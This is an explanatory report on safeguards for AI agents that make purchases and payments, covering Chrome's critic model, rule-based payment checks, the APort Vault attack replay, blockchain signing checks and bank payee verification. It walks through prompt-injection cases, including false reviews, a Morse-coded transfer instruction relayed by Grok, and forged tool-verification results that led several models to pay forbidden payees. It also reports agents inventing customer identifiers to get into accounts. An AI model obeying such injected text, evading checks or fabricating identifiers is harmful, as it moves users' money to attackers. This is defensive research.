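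The critic can also be wrong. It is a language model, and language models proved unreliable as judges in the APort Vault experiment, a payment test.

### False statements behind plausible actions

Because the critic doesn't read the page, it can't check whether the reason for an action is true. Suppose a review falsely claims that the shop has replaced the $24 shirt with a $29 one. The planner proposes the $29 shirt, which is blue, medium and under $30, so the critic would probably approve it. It would probably also approve a payment based on a forged Harlow Paper invoice.

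*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attack that could cause harm later. A phishing site imitates the user's bank and gives a false phone number. The agent may recognize the site as fake at the time, but the number stays in its chat history, and the agent may repeat it when the user asks how to call the bank. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't carry out this attack, but they found that Gemini in Chrome used earlier chats when answering questions in other tabs.

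An action's description can also fail to show its effect. Zverev and colleagues point out that the same click command may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the site's code. The critic therefore has to judge the click by what it appears to do.

The paper's alternative, SPIDES, tracks where text came from instead of judging whether an action seems sensible. Owners of trusted sites label the parts of each page that outsiders wrote, and the software replaces those parts with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can choose to read a hidden part, but from then on it needs the user's approval for any click or form on a trusted site. If it read the false review about the shirt, it would therefore have to ask the user before making the purchase.

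In tests on 28 simulated websites with five models, none of the 56 attacks against SPIDES succeeded, even though the attacker could dictate every model response that untrusted text could have influenced. The agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model. An earlier system, UCM, also hid untrusted text from the planning model but let a second model pass along limited answers about it. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks against UCM succeeded, so isolation alone did not keep false data from steering the agent.

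SPIDES depends on website owners to do the labelling, and few have a reason to do it yet. It would also treat a false statement by the shop itself as trustworthy.

### The layers around the critic

Google surrounds the critic with several other safeguards, only some of them deterministic.

| Safeguard | How it decides | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | A model compares the action with the user's goal | No |
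| Limits on sites | A model judges whether a site is relevant, and the browser enforces the result | Only the enforcement |
| Check on web addresses the model writes | Code allows only known, public addresses | Yes |
| Sensitive sites, such as banks | Code compares the site with a fixed list, then asks the user | Yes |
| Confirmation before a payment | Google doesn't specify how the agent recognizes a payment | Probably not entirely |
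| Injection classifier | A trained model examines every page | No |

The limits on sites extend a browser rule, the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. An agent can get around that rule because it can read one site and type what it finds into the next. Google's design therefore gives each task one list of sites the agent may read and a second list of sites where it may also click and type. For the T-shirt, the shop would be on the second list, a site with a sizing chart might be on the first, and the user's webmail would be on neither. An injection in the shop's reviews could not then make the agent open the user's email. It could still make the agent propose buying a gift card from the same shop, so the critic must also examine each action.

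A variant of the critic checks each new site before the agent visits it, again without seeing page content. The separate check on web addresses guards against one kind of data leak, in which a planner controlled by an attacker writes a private detail into an address on the attacker's site and opens it.

Google did not release the full design at first. Parker writes that the initial version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February 2026. When they asked Gemini in Chrome about a page, it read content embedded from other sites. The list of readable sites should prevent this when the content is unrelated, so the partial release may explain the result. They also found it unclear how Google decides which sites are relevant.

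The researchers tried an injection themselves by asking Chrome's agent to do what a page instructed, but the model refused. Their attempt was deliberately naive because they were studying what an agent could do after a successful injection. The refusal doesn't show whether a better attack would have succeeded or whether the critic would have stopped one.

The injection classifier runs while the planner is working, so it adds little delay. If it flags a page, it can block actions based on that page. Google gives no error rates for it, and other classifiers of this kind have done poorly on web pages.

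### Asking the user before paying

The user is the last safeguard before a payment. When Google launched the agent as auto browse in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the user had to press the buy button. The agent also needs the user's permission before Chrome's password manager signs in to a site, and the model never receives the password.

This arrangement is stronger than the one in the *GreyZone* banking test, where the misled model itself prompted the user to confirm the payment. A user who presses the shop's own button sees the item and the total on the shop's page and doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. In the T-shirt example, the user could notice the gift card in the cart even if the critic had missed it. However, if the whole shop is fake, the page is part of the deception.

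Google's descriptions differ on how firm the requirement is. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent "may ask" the user to take over steps such as finalizing financial transactions, and warns that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. But *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a post for business customers, says Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. A company should plan on the weaker wording, because the agent can pause before a payment only if something recognizes the step as a payment, and a button marked "Continue" might charge a saved card.

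Users also have to read what they approve. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often failed to notice security warnings and grew careless after seeing many of them. Asking only before payments and other serious steps reduces the number of prompts, but the agent does everything before those steps on its own. A later version of Google's help page describes an added step in which the user checks the agent's plan before it begins. The user can then catch a misunderstood request, but not an attack on a page the agent hasn't opened yet.

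### What Google has changed and measured since

*Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, could now use Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts and saved credentials. By October, auto browse had reached paying subscribers in India, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026). Both report that sensitive actions still need the user's approval.

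Berschadski's 4 August post describes the critic much as Parker did, as an isolated model that sees only metadata. The post presents the critic as part of auto browse and mentions Spark separately, so it isn't clear whether the critic also checks Spark's actions. Berschadski suggests that finance teams use an agent to log in to several billing sites, collect invoices and reconcile them. For such work, Chrome's browsing history now marks the pages that the agent visited, and companies can hold the agent to their existing rules on data transfers. The agent can't open records that the employee using it isn't authorized to see.

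Neither post reports how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it vetoes. Google must have some of these figures, because Parker says it runs automated attacks on the agent and measures their success rate after every engineering change. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 don't provide them, because they measured the models without their surrounding filters. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach, which encourages people to look for failures but doesn't produce a failure rate.

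### The measured cost of a verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar arrangement in customer service. The study used τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. The agent was given 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation, and 115 retail tasks, such as updating an order. A task counted as complete if the database ended in the right state. It counted as safely complete only if the agent had also followed the company's rules by verifying the customer's identity, getting explicit confirmation before irreversible changes, and not inventing identifiers.

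In the version with a verifier, the same language model planned the next step, wrote the tool call, and then checked the call against the company's rules. If the verifier rejected the call, the agent received the reason and tried again, up to three attempts in all. After a third rejection, the software carried out the last call anyway.

In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a flight supposedly booked 10 hours earlier. The agent was about to grant it, but the verifier rejected it because the reservation record showed that the booking was outside the 24-hour limit. Chrome's critic couldn't have caught this error if the date appeared only on the page. The verifier had access to the record, and the study had no attacker who might have tampered with it.

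Across the whole study, the verifier made little difference to safe completion.

| Model | Tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
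| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The largest gain was for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, where safe completions rose from one in 150 runs to seven. A verifier without the written company rules did about as well, with eight safe completions.

Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where almost every retail task that this model completed still involved a violation. Much of the difference is probably due to the verifier's instructions, which required it to approve any customer search tool because an agent has to search before it can verify anyone. But the most common violation was inventing identifiers, sometimes in those searches. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with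 the ZIP code 12345 and got into an account. A verifier with these instructions would have had to approve the search.

The researchers propose, but didn't test, a deterministic check in code that would reject any identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result. The check would also have to accept identifiers from the customer's messages, or customers couldn't log in.

They attribute the poor results mainly to agents' inability to recover after a rejection, but their figures only weakly support this. Runs with verifier rejections but no other errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors. These small models usually failed whether or not the verifier rejected anything.

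Allowing more turns, or exchanges with the customer, helped some agents finish tasks but did not make them safer. The study varied the turn limit, not the length of the tasks. On airline tasks, GLM-4-9B's completion rate rose from 14.0% after 10 turns to 25.3% after 30 with the verifier, and from 14.7% to 28.7% without it. GPT-OSS-20B gained almost nothing after 15 turns. In a separate set of retail runs, its completion rate rose from 3.2% with a 15-turn limit to 5.2% with 30 turns, then stayed there up to 80. Safe completion remained near zero at every limit.

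Further retries would not have helped much either. More than 95% of the verifier's rejections were followed by an attempt it accepted. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. Chrome returns control to the user after repeated vetoes, which suits such cases better than carrying out the rejected action, especially if the action is a payment.

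The version with planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per conversation. Part of that increase came from the added planning step. Chrome's agent needs a planner anyway, and its critic reads a short description instead of a whole conversation, so the critic probably increases token use by a much smaller proportion.

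## Fixed rules applied to every transfer: the APort Vault experiment

A deterministic check can replace or back up a model-based one such as Chrome's critic. It pauses each tool call, compares the call's fields with fixed rules, and lets the payment tool run only if the call passes every rule. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such check, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a "passport", a digitally signed file that lists its permissions and limits. If the checking service is unavailable, the payment doesn't go through. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

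Simple rules such as a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients could have prevented some real losses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code. The chatbot Grok decoded it and passed it to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. Either rule could have stopped that payment, as well as Lobstar Wilde's transfer, which was apparently a mistake.

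### Four rules and two transfers

Suppose Harlow Paper's customer sets four rules for its agent. The customer has already paid out $2,900 today when the agent submits the real Harlow invoice and then a forged one.

| Rule | Real invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The account must be on the allowlist | Ends in 4471: pass | Ends in 9026: **fail** |
| At most $2,500 per payment | $1,840: pass | $1,840: pass |
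| At most $10,000 per day | $2,900 + $1,840 = $4,740: pass | $4,740 + $1,840 = $6,580: pass |
| The payment must carry the code of an open purchase order | PO-3127, open: pass | PO-3140, open: pass |
| Result | Paid | Refused |

The system refuses a transfer that fails any one rule. The allowlist check has to compare account numbers, because a forger can copy the supplier's name. Someone must still confirm that an account belongs to Harlow before adding it to the list.

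The fourth rule is only as reliable as the record it depends on. In a public contest that Uchibeke ran in March 2026, one level required an audit code, but the software checked only the code's format. Uchibeke's *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* reports that the winner found the permitted payee by repeatedly calling a verification tool, then persuaded the model to reveal the format. Players succeeded in 87.2% of attempts at that level, with payments that the rules allowed. Checking the code against a list of open orders would have been a stronger test.

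### Making lists and limits work

The software checks the daily limit against a running total, which can be out of date when two payments arrive together. Suppose the company has spent $7,500 and the agent submits two payments of $1,840 at once. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $9,340, so both pass and the company spends $11,180 in total. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, prevents this by reserving the amount in the same step as the check. The spending ledger in *TrustBound* (2026) also reserves money for each payment attempt in one step.

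Without a running total, an attacker could split a large theft into many small payments. The March version of the Open Agent Passport had this weakness, which Uchibeke acknowledged, because it evaluated each call separately. The draft of the next version adds totals over time.

Wang's protocol runs eight checks in a fixed order, including a limit per payment, an allowlist and a budget. It can also require review of an agent's first payment. A payment that fails goes to a person for review. An attacker could generate so many requests, say 50 in half an hour, that the person starts approving them without looking. To protect the rules themselves, the protocol requires the owner's signed approval to add an address to the allowlist, and a fingerprint or face scan to clear the list.

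Companies can have a model draft rules from a written policy, but if the model works from text an attacker has influenced, the rules may permit payments to the attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested rules that a model generated from an agent's summary of an earlier session. The user had named the right payee, but the agent had also read a notice giving the attacker's account. The generated rules permitted the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while rules generated from the user's own words never permitted it.

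An agent that buys from unfamiliar shops can't rely on a list of known payees. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes checking where the payee's details came from. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the software refuses an account number from any other source. In AgentDojo tests with the model Qwen3-max, this reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero and lowered utility by 2.0 percentage points. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a similar rule for payment recipients, and its agents' utility under attack stayed within 4.18 points of unguarded agents' utility. But if the bill is forged and the rules treat it as the trusted source, the payment passes the check.

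A payment can be wrong even when both the amount and the payee are approved. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves a usual recipient and one alternative for each payout, and allows at most one switch to an alternative. The payer decides to switch the 12-unit payout, but the payment service can't verify that decision before the money is due.

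A cap of 12 units on total payments to alternatives is the lowest that allows the intended switch. Under that cap, a hijacked agent can pay 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the other three alternatives, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the rule instead allows only one payment to an alternative, the worst loss is 16 units, with 12 going to the old recipient and 4 to one wrong alternative. No rule can reduce this loss further without blocking a plan that the payer approved, unless information about which plan is current reaches the service in time.

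All these rules work only if the agent can't bypass the check. If it can read a company card's number, as it can with Mercury's cards, a check on the `send_payment` tool won't stop it from typing that number into a shop's payment page, where only the card's own limits would apply.

### From a prize contest to 225,964 test runs

Uchibeke's March contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk a simulated bank's agent into transferring money. In *APort Vault* (September 2026), Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

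Each attack ran in two forms, one with only the attacker's final message and one with the whole series of messages. Each form ran with and without the check. Without it, any transfer the model requested went ahead, while with it, ordinary code first compared the transfer with the rules. The models, prompts and tools were the same with and without the check. Some planned runs failed or never took place, which left 225,964 runs.

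The contest had five levels, each with its own rules.

| Level | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any payee, up to $50,000 per payment |
| 2 | Three payees, up to $2,500 per payment |
| 3 | One payee, up to $500 per payment, with a daily limit |
| 4 | One payee, up to $1,000 per payment, with further limits and required codes |
| 5 | No payments |

Only Levels 2 to 4 test whether the check can separate permitted payees from forbidden ones. At Level 5, the model's instructions told it to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. The check was bound to refuse every call at this level, and it refused all 9,385. Players complained on the contest's CTFtime page (2026) that nobody could win the level, and Uchibeke confirms in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* that it was deliberately unwinnable.

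The March paper emphasized that attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts at Level 1 and in none at Level 5. This gap is mostly because Level 1's rules allow almost any payment, while Level 5's allow none. The September paper excludes Level 5 from its main result.

### Payments to forbidden payees

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
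| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden payee | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because three models had missing or incomplete runs with the check. In 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model, attack and form, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

The check achieved this result while refusing only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it evaluated. Of the refused calls, 148 named a forbidden payee, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 broke a limit and nine lacked a required code. The payments it allowed varied little, though. Of the 25,370 runs with a payment, three were at Level 3 and 24,814 were at Level 4, where the agent's instructions told it to process documented transfers to the one permitted payee.

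The zero was also close to inevitable, because Uchibeke counted payments to payees who were not on the list, and the check refuses exactly those payments. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the code worked as written on thousands of strange inputs. When nothing enforced the payee rule, models broke it in 140 runs (0.18%), a figure nobody could have worked out in advance.

### How much a zero can prove

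None of the 69,297 runs with the check produced a forbidden payment, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.38% of sessions, at 95% confidence. The runs came from 790 contest sessions. If each session independently had a probability p of producing a forbidden payment, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^790. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/790, or 0.38%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

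Applying the same method to the 69,297 runs would give a limit of 0.0043%, but that would treat each run as independent evidence. Within a session, players tend to try variations on the same idea, and Uchibeke then sent each attempt to 14 models in up to two forms. An average session supplied about 88 runs, and if the check withstood one, it would probably withstand the others.

The failures without the check were just as clustered. One session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, and all 140 came from 24 of the 790 sessions. That 3.0% share of sessions is the better figure to compare with the 0.38% limit.

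Neither figure applies to other kinds of attackers. Most players made false claims of authority or simply asked for transfers, and few tried to exploit sequences of tool calls. Code that compares an account with a list fails because it has a bug, the list is wrong, or somebody finds a way around it, not at random. A contest about persuading a chatbot tests those possibilities only lightly.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments even without the check, but by the same arithmetic each could still fail in up to about 0.38% of sessions. A company that relied on one of these models instead of fixed rules also couldn't inspect it to see which payees it would accept, as it can with the check's code and list. Switching models would probably defeat a known attack, since none of the 2,809 attacks at these levels worked on more than five models, but a different attack might work on the new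 model.

### A forged verification result

Most of the forbidden payments came from a single technique: faking a result from the simulated bank's tool for verifying recipients. In 103 attempts, all at Level 2, players included text in their messages that made it look as if the tool had already approved the recipient.

When Uchibeke replayed the full series of messages without the check, these attempts produced 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 runs. They misled seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max. When Uchibeke replayed only the final message, they produced one forbidden payment in 532 runs.

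The forgery probably exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, because the players' text imitated the style of a tool's result. The model may then be following its instructions to pay verified recipients, because the recipient appears to be verified.

The rule engine never receives the conversation, so it was not misled. It takes the recipient from the tool call and looks for it on the list. In 1,234 runs of the same full conversations with the check in place, no forbidden payment went through.

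A check also has to do the verification itself or read the result directly from the tool. If it relied on a field such as `verified=true` that the model had filled in, a forged result could get through.

### Why a model judge missed confirmed payments

Uchibeke also had two language models read the transcripts and judge whether each attack had succeeded. Grok 4.6 identified 99.1% of the outcomes that code had confirmed from the executed transfers. Mistral Medium 3.5 identified 64.4% and missed 3,356.

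These figures cover all five levels, including Level 1, where the rules permitted any payee. Uchibeke doesn't explain the misses, but nearly all of them must have come from Level 5, because Levels 2 to 4 had only 140 confirmed outcomes and the two judges agreed almost perfectly at Level 1.

Level 5 transcripts were confusing because the instructions told the model to request the transfer and said a guard would block it, but runs without the check had no guard. Of the 5,362 runs with a completed payment, 3,683 sent money to the bank's own addresses, not to an attacker. Mistral may have classified many of these as unsuccessful attacks, which would be reasonable from the transcript. But the agent had no permission to pay anyone, so any completed payment broke the rule.

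A model judge has to interpret what counts as a violation, whereas the code only had to find a completed transfer and compare it with the rules. The judges also used 47.4% of the tokens in the experiment.

### What the experiment did not test

Every request in the experiment came from an attack, so the experiment didn't measure how often the check refuses honest payments. The check allowed more than 99% of the transfers it evaluated, but that doesn't show how it would treat a company's real invoices. An allowlist would block payment of every new supplier's first invoice until someone added the account, and a low payment limit would block an unusually large but genuine bill.

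The experiment also doesn't show whether the payments made in 25,370 runs were legitimate. Somebody was trying to manipulate the agent in all of these runs. The money went to permitted payees, but Uchibeke did not assess whether the stated reason for any payment was true. An allowlist will let a payment through if an attacker persuades an agent to pay Harlow Paper for an order that never existed, or if a permitted supplier inflates its invoices. The purchase-order rule would catch some of these payments, and the limits would cap the rest.

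Uchibeke designed, ran and analyzed the experiment alone, and also founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. To offset this conflict of interest, Uchibeke published the rules, the scoring code and most of the results, so others can recompute the main counts. The data don't show how the check performs in a real bank, because the contest used a simulated one with a single transfer tool. The replay also used a local copy of the check that was slightly stricter at Level 4 than the published version.

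### When the facts change after the check

A check can be correct when it runs and out of date when the payment goes through. By then, another payment may have used up the budget, or someone may have changed the supplier's account record. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 66 tasks that tested three remedies. Together, they reduced the rate of such flaws in agents' actions only from 12% to 8%. One remedy merged the tool that checks with the tool that acts, which left less time between the check and the action.

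The problem is worse on a blockchain, where outsiders can see a pending transaction and act before it executes. A trader can buy a token before the agent does, pushing up its price, then sell it after the agent has overpaid. The owner of a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, may be able to replace its code, and the owner of a token may be able to raise the fee on each transfer.

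In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) proposes a check that still applies when the transaction executes. The agent's money is in a smart contract wallet, and separate software holds the signing key. A transaction goes through five steps.

1. The agent proposes a transaction, and the software runs it on a copy of the blockchain's current state.
2. The software records the effects, such as changes in the wallet's balances, amounts received by payees, and permissions that let others spend from the wallet.
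3. A solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, looks for a case that breaks the owner's rules. It considers every price within 0.5% of the current one. If it finds a violation, the software refuses to sign.
4. The software sets minimum results for the real transaction. The solver must prove that any outcome meeting them also satisfies the rules on value.
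5. The wallet executes the transaction and tests these conditions in one indivisible step. If any condition fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction.

One of Ghosh's rules limits the loss on a trade to 3% of the value sent, plus $25. Suppose the agent exchanges $10,000 of a dollar-linked token for ether, and the simulation shows it receiving ether worth $9,900. At the worst prices in the allowed range, the tokens sent are worth $10,050 and the ether received is worth $9,850.50, a loss of $199.50. The limit is 0.03 × $10,050 + $25 = $326.50, so the trade passes.

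The software then requires the real trade to deliver at least 99% of the simulated ether. At the worst prices, that amount would be worth about $9,752, a loss of about $298, which is still within the limit. If another trader's activity would push the result below 99%, the wallet cancels the trade.

Ghosh tested this design on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 legitimate. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 60 of each kind. It compared each transaction with the user's task, either with or without the simulation's results.

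| Safeguard | Scenarios | Harm prevented | Legitimate scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | All 260 | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and solver only | All 260 | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Proof-Gated Signing | All 260 | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| Model judge | Subset of 120 | 58.3% | 85% |
| Model judge with simulation | Subset of 120 | 58.3% | 98% |

On the same subset, Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of the harm.

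In 50 of the harmful scenarios, something changed between the check and the execution. Simulation and the solver alone missed all 50, and the allowlist missed 40. With Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. In one group, the agent paid a permitted payee in a token whose owner then raised the transfer fee to between 30% and 90%. The right amount left the wallet, so a test of the wallet's balance would have passed, and only the condition on what the payee received stopped the payment.

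The simulation made the model judge worse at spotting one such attack. In five scenarios, an attacker replaced a trading contract's code after the check. The judge approved two of the five without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation had run before the change and showed no problem. The judge did better on another attack, refusing all five trades in which the agent had set no minimum price, before anyone had exploited them. But it also refused all five harmless trades with the same omission. These groups are very small, but they suggest that a model can detect a risky plan that has not yet broken a rule.

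Proof-Gated Signing failed in nine scenarios, all of the same kind. The agent made many trades with an attacker's contract, and each lost about 1.8%, which the 3% rule allowed. Only the $5,000 session loss budget stopped the trades, after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Lowering the budget would limit such losses but block more honest trading, because ordinary fees also count towards it. In a separate test of 200 ordinary transactions over five sessions, the budget blocked nine.

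Ghosh designed both the safeguard and the scenarios, so the percentages don't predict how the safeguard would perform against other people's attacks. An audit of an early draft found that the software counted the amount the agent intended to pay instead of the amount the payee received. Ghosh then added the transfer-fee scenarios. The solver could not have found that mistake because it could prove only that a transaction satisfied the rules as written.

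## Checking the payee against bank records and sanctions lists

An allowlist can't help with a new supplier, or an existing one that announces a new account, until someone confirms who holds the account. The payee's bank has that information on record. Since 9 October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer customers a check against those records, called Verification of Payee, before a transfer in euros. Banks also compare names with sanctions lists, which identify people and organizations they must not pay.

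### How Verification of Payee works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires banks to offer the check. Under earlier law, a bank had carried out a transfer correctly if it sent the money to the account number it was given, and it did not have to verify the payee's name. Fraudsters could exploit this with forged invoices like Harlow's.

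The European Payments Council's *Verification Of Payee Scheme Rulebook* (2024) describes how banks run the check.

1. The payer, or an agent acting for the payer, gives the payer's bank a name and an IBAN.
2. The payer's bank checks the IBAN's structure, finds the payee's bank in a shared directory, and sends it both details.
3. The payee's bank compares them with its own record of the account holder.
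4. It answers match, close match, no match, or check not possible.
5. The payer's bank passes on any answer other than a match. With a close match, it also gives the account holder's name. With the last two answers, it warns that the money may go to an account that the named payee doesn't hold.
6. The payer decides whether to send the money.

The banks must complete the exchange within five seconds, and preferably within one. If no response arrives in time, the payer's bank reports that the check was not possible, according to the *Verification Of Payee rulebook digest* from Mambu, which sells the service.

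The regulation requires banks to let a customer authorize a transfer regardless of the check's result. A customer who ignores a correct warning generally bears the loss, because a bank that has performed the check properly isn't liable for a transfer to the wrong account. If the payer's bank fails to perform the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer without delay. If the payee's bank caused the failure, it must compensate the payer's bank.

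These rules assume that a person reads the warning. An agent could receive it and proceed without telling the office manager. It is unclear whether the bank counts as having informed the payer if only software received the warning. The regulation is clearer when the agent's supplier is also a payment initiation provider, a regulated firm that places orders with a customer's bank. If such a firm fills in the payee's details itself, it is responsible for their accuracy.

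### Three invoices

Suppose Harlow Paper bills in euros and its customer's agent receives three invoices in Harlow's name. "Harlow Paper" is a trading name, and the company's bank account is under its legal name, Harlow Paper GmbH.

| Invoice | Name the agent submits | Who holds the account | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged, with the account number swapped | Harlow Paper | D. Marsh, the forger | No match |
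| Genuine | Harlow Paper | Harlow Paper GmbH | Close match |
| Forged, asking for payment to a "billing partner" | Northgate Billing | Northgate Billing, the forger's company | Match |

Only the first answer clearly points to fraud. The payee's name would look right to the manager, but the forger can't change the bank's record, so checking the name against it exposes the mismatch.

The check returns a less favorable result for the genuine invoice than for the second forgery. The forgery's match is correct because Northgate Billing holds the account. The check confirms that a name and an account belong together, but not that the customer owes that payee any money. To stop this payment, the agent's software would have to compare "Northgate Billing" with the supplier file or the purchase order.

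A shared record of suspicious accounts might also help. Since May 2026, France has had a national file of accounts that banks have flagged for fraud risk, according to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the country's payment security body. Northgate's account could be in the file if the forger had used it before, but not if it was newly opened.

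### What an agent should do with a close match

The payee's bank decides how similar two names must be, because the rulebook prescribes no matching method. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) lists differences in punctuation, word order and company suffixes such as GmbH as close matches. Mambu's digest adds swapped letters, letters that sound alike, and a limited number of typos. A bank can't count names that differ too much as close matches, because each close match reveals the account holder's name, and people could use the service to collect names.

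An agent built to finish its task might copy the name the bank returned into the payment order and try again. The second check would produce a full match but prove nothing, because the bank would be comparing its record with itself. The software should therefore keep the first result and prevent the model from replacing the name.

The returned name is best compared with a record that existed before the invoice arrived. If the supplier file already lists Harlow Paper GmbH as the legal name, ordinary code can approve the payee. If it doesn't, a person should call Harlow on a number already on file, then save the confirmed name so that later invoices produce a full match.

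A language model could judge that "GmbH" makes no difference, and it would usually be right. But the names alone don't show which company supplied the paper. A forger could register Harlow Papers GmbH and open an account in that name, which might also give a close match.

Banks may also let customers check a company's VAT number or another official identifier instead of its name, provided the payee's bank has it on record. This avoids problems with trading names and spelling. The number has to come from the supplier file, since a forger could print their own company's number on the invoice.

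### How often the names match

Luxembourg's banking association reported the country's first results in ABBL's *Verification of payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*.

| Answer | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Match | 60% |
| Close match | 19% |
| No match | 14% |
| Not possible | 7% |

An agent that paid only after a full match would stop 400 of every 1,000 payments with this mix of answers. Most of those payments would be legitimate. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* explains that payers make typing errors, and that payees share accounts or use names that differ from their official ones.

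By a rough calculation, very few "no match" results involve fraud. The French Observatoire's figures imply about 6.4 billion transfers in 2025, of which some 290,000, or one in 22,000, were fraudulent. If 14% of transfers gave a "no match", as in Luxembourg, and these included every fraudulent transfer, about one "no match" in 3,100 would involve fraud. This gives only a sense of scale, because the two countries may differ and many checks repeat earlier ones or never lead to a transfer.

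The alarms are more useful than this ratio suggests. Once a company corrects an honest supplier's name in its supplier file, that supplier should stop causing them. A "no match" result for a supplier whose name and account matched last month would then be a much stronger sign of trouble.

Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a February 2026 survey in which 68% of Latvians had noticed the check. Half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers by pointing out a mismatch, but their answers don't separate fraud from typing errors.

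French fraud figures can't yet show the effect of the payee check. Beau and Lasalle (2026), in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, report that fraud in which criminals manipulate the payer cost €376 million through online-banking transfers in 2025, up from €244 million in 2024, but the check was in force for less than three months of 2025. The category also includes fraud by criminals who pose as bank advisers, and a victim who trusts the caller may approve a payment despite a warning.

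Britain has had a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, since 2020. Pay.UK, which runs it, reports in *Verification of payee implementation* that more than 320 organizations use it, including over 99% of all organizations that initiate Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers. These figures don't show how often names match or how much fraud the service prevents.

### Matching names against sanctions lists

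Sanctions screening looks for a payee's name on a list of people and organizations under sanctions, so it may have to compare the name with every entry, whereas Verification of Payee compares it with a single account. The name on a payment often differs from the one on the list because someone has abbreviated it, misspelled it or transliterated it from another alphabet. Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores similarity instead of requiring identical text.

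One common score uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one name into the other:

score = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer name)

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff study, gives "NPC International" as an example of a listed name. "NVC International", the name of a different organization, differs by one character out of 17, counting the space, so its similarity score is 100 × (1 − 1/17), or about 94.

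"N.P.C. Int'l" is an abbreviation of the listed organization's name. It adds three periods, replaces one letter with an apostrophe, and drops eight letters, for a total of 12 edits. The score is 100 × (1 − 12/17), or 29. A system that flags every score above 80 would stop the innocent organization and let the listed one through.

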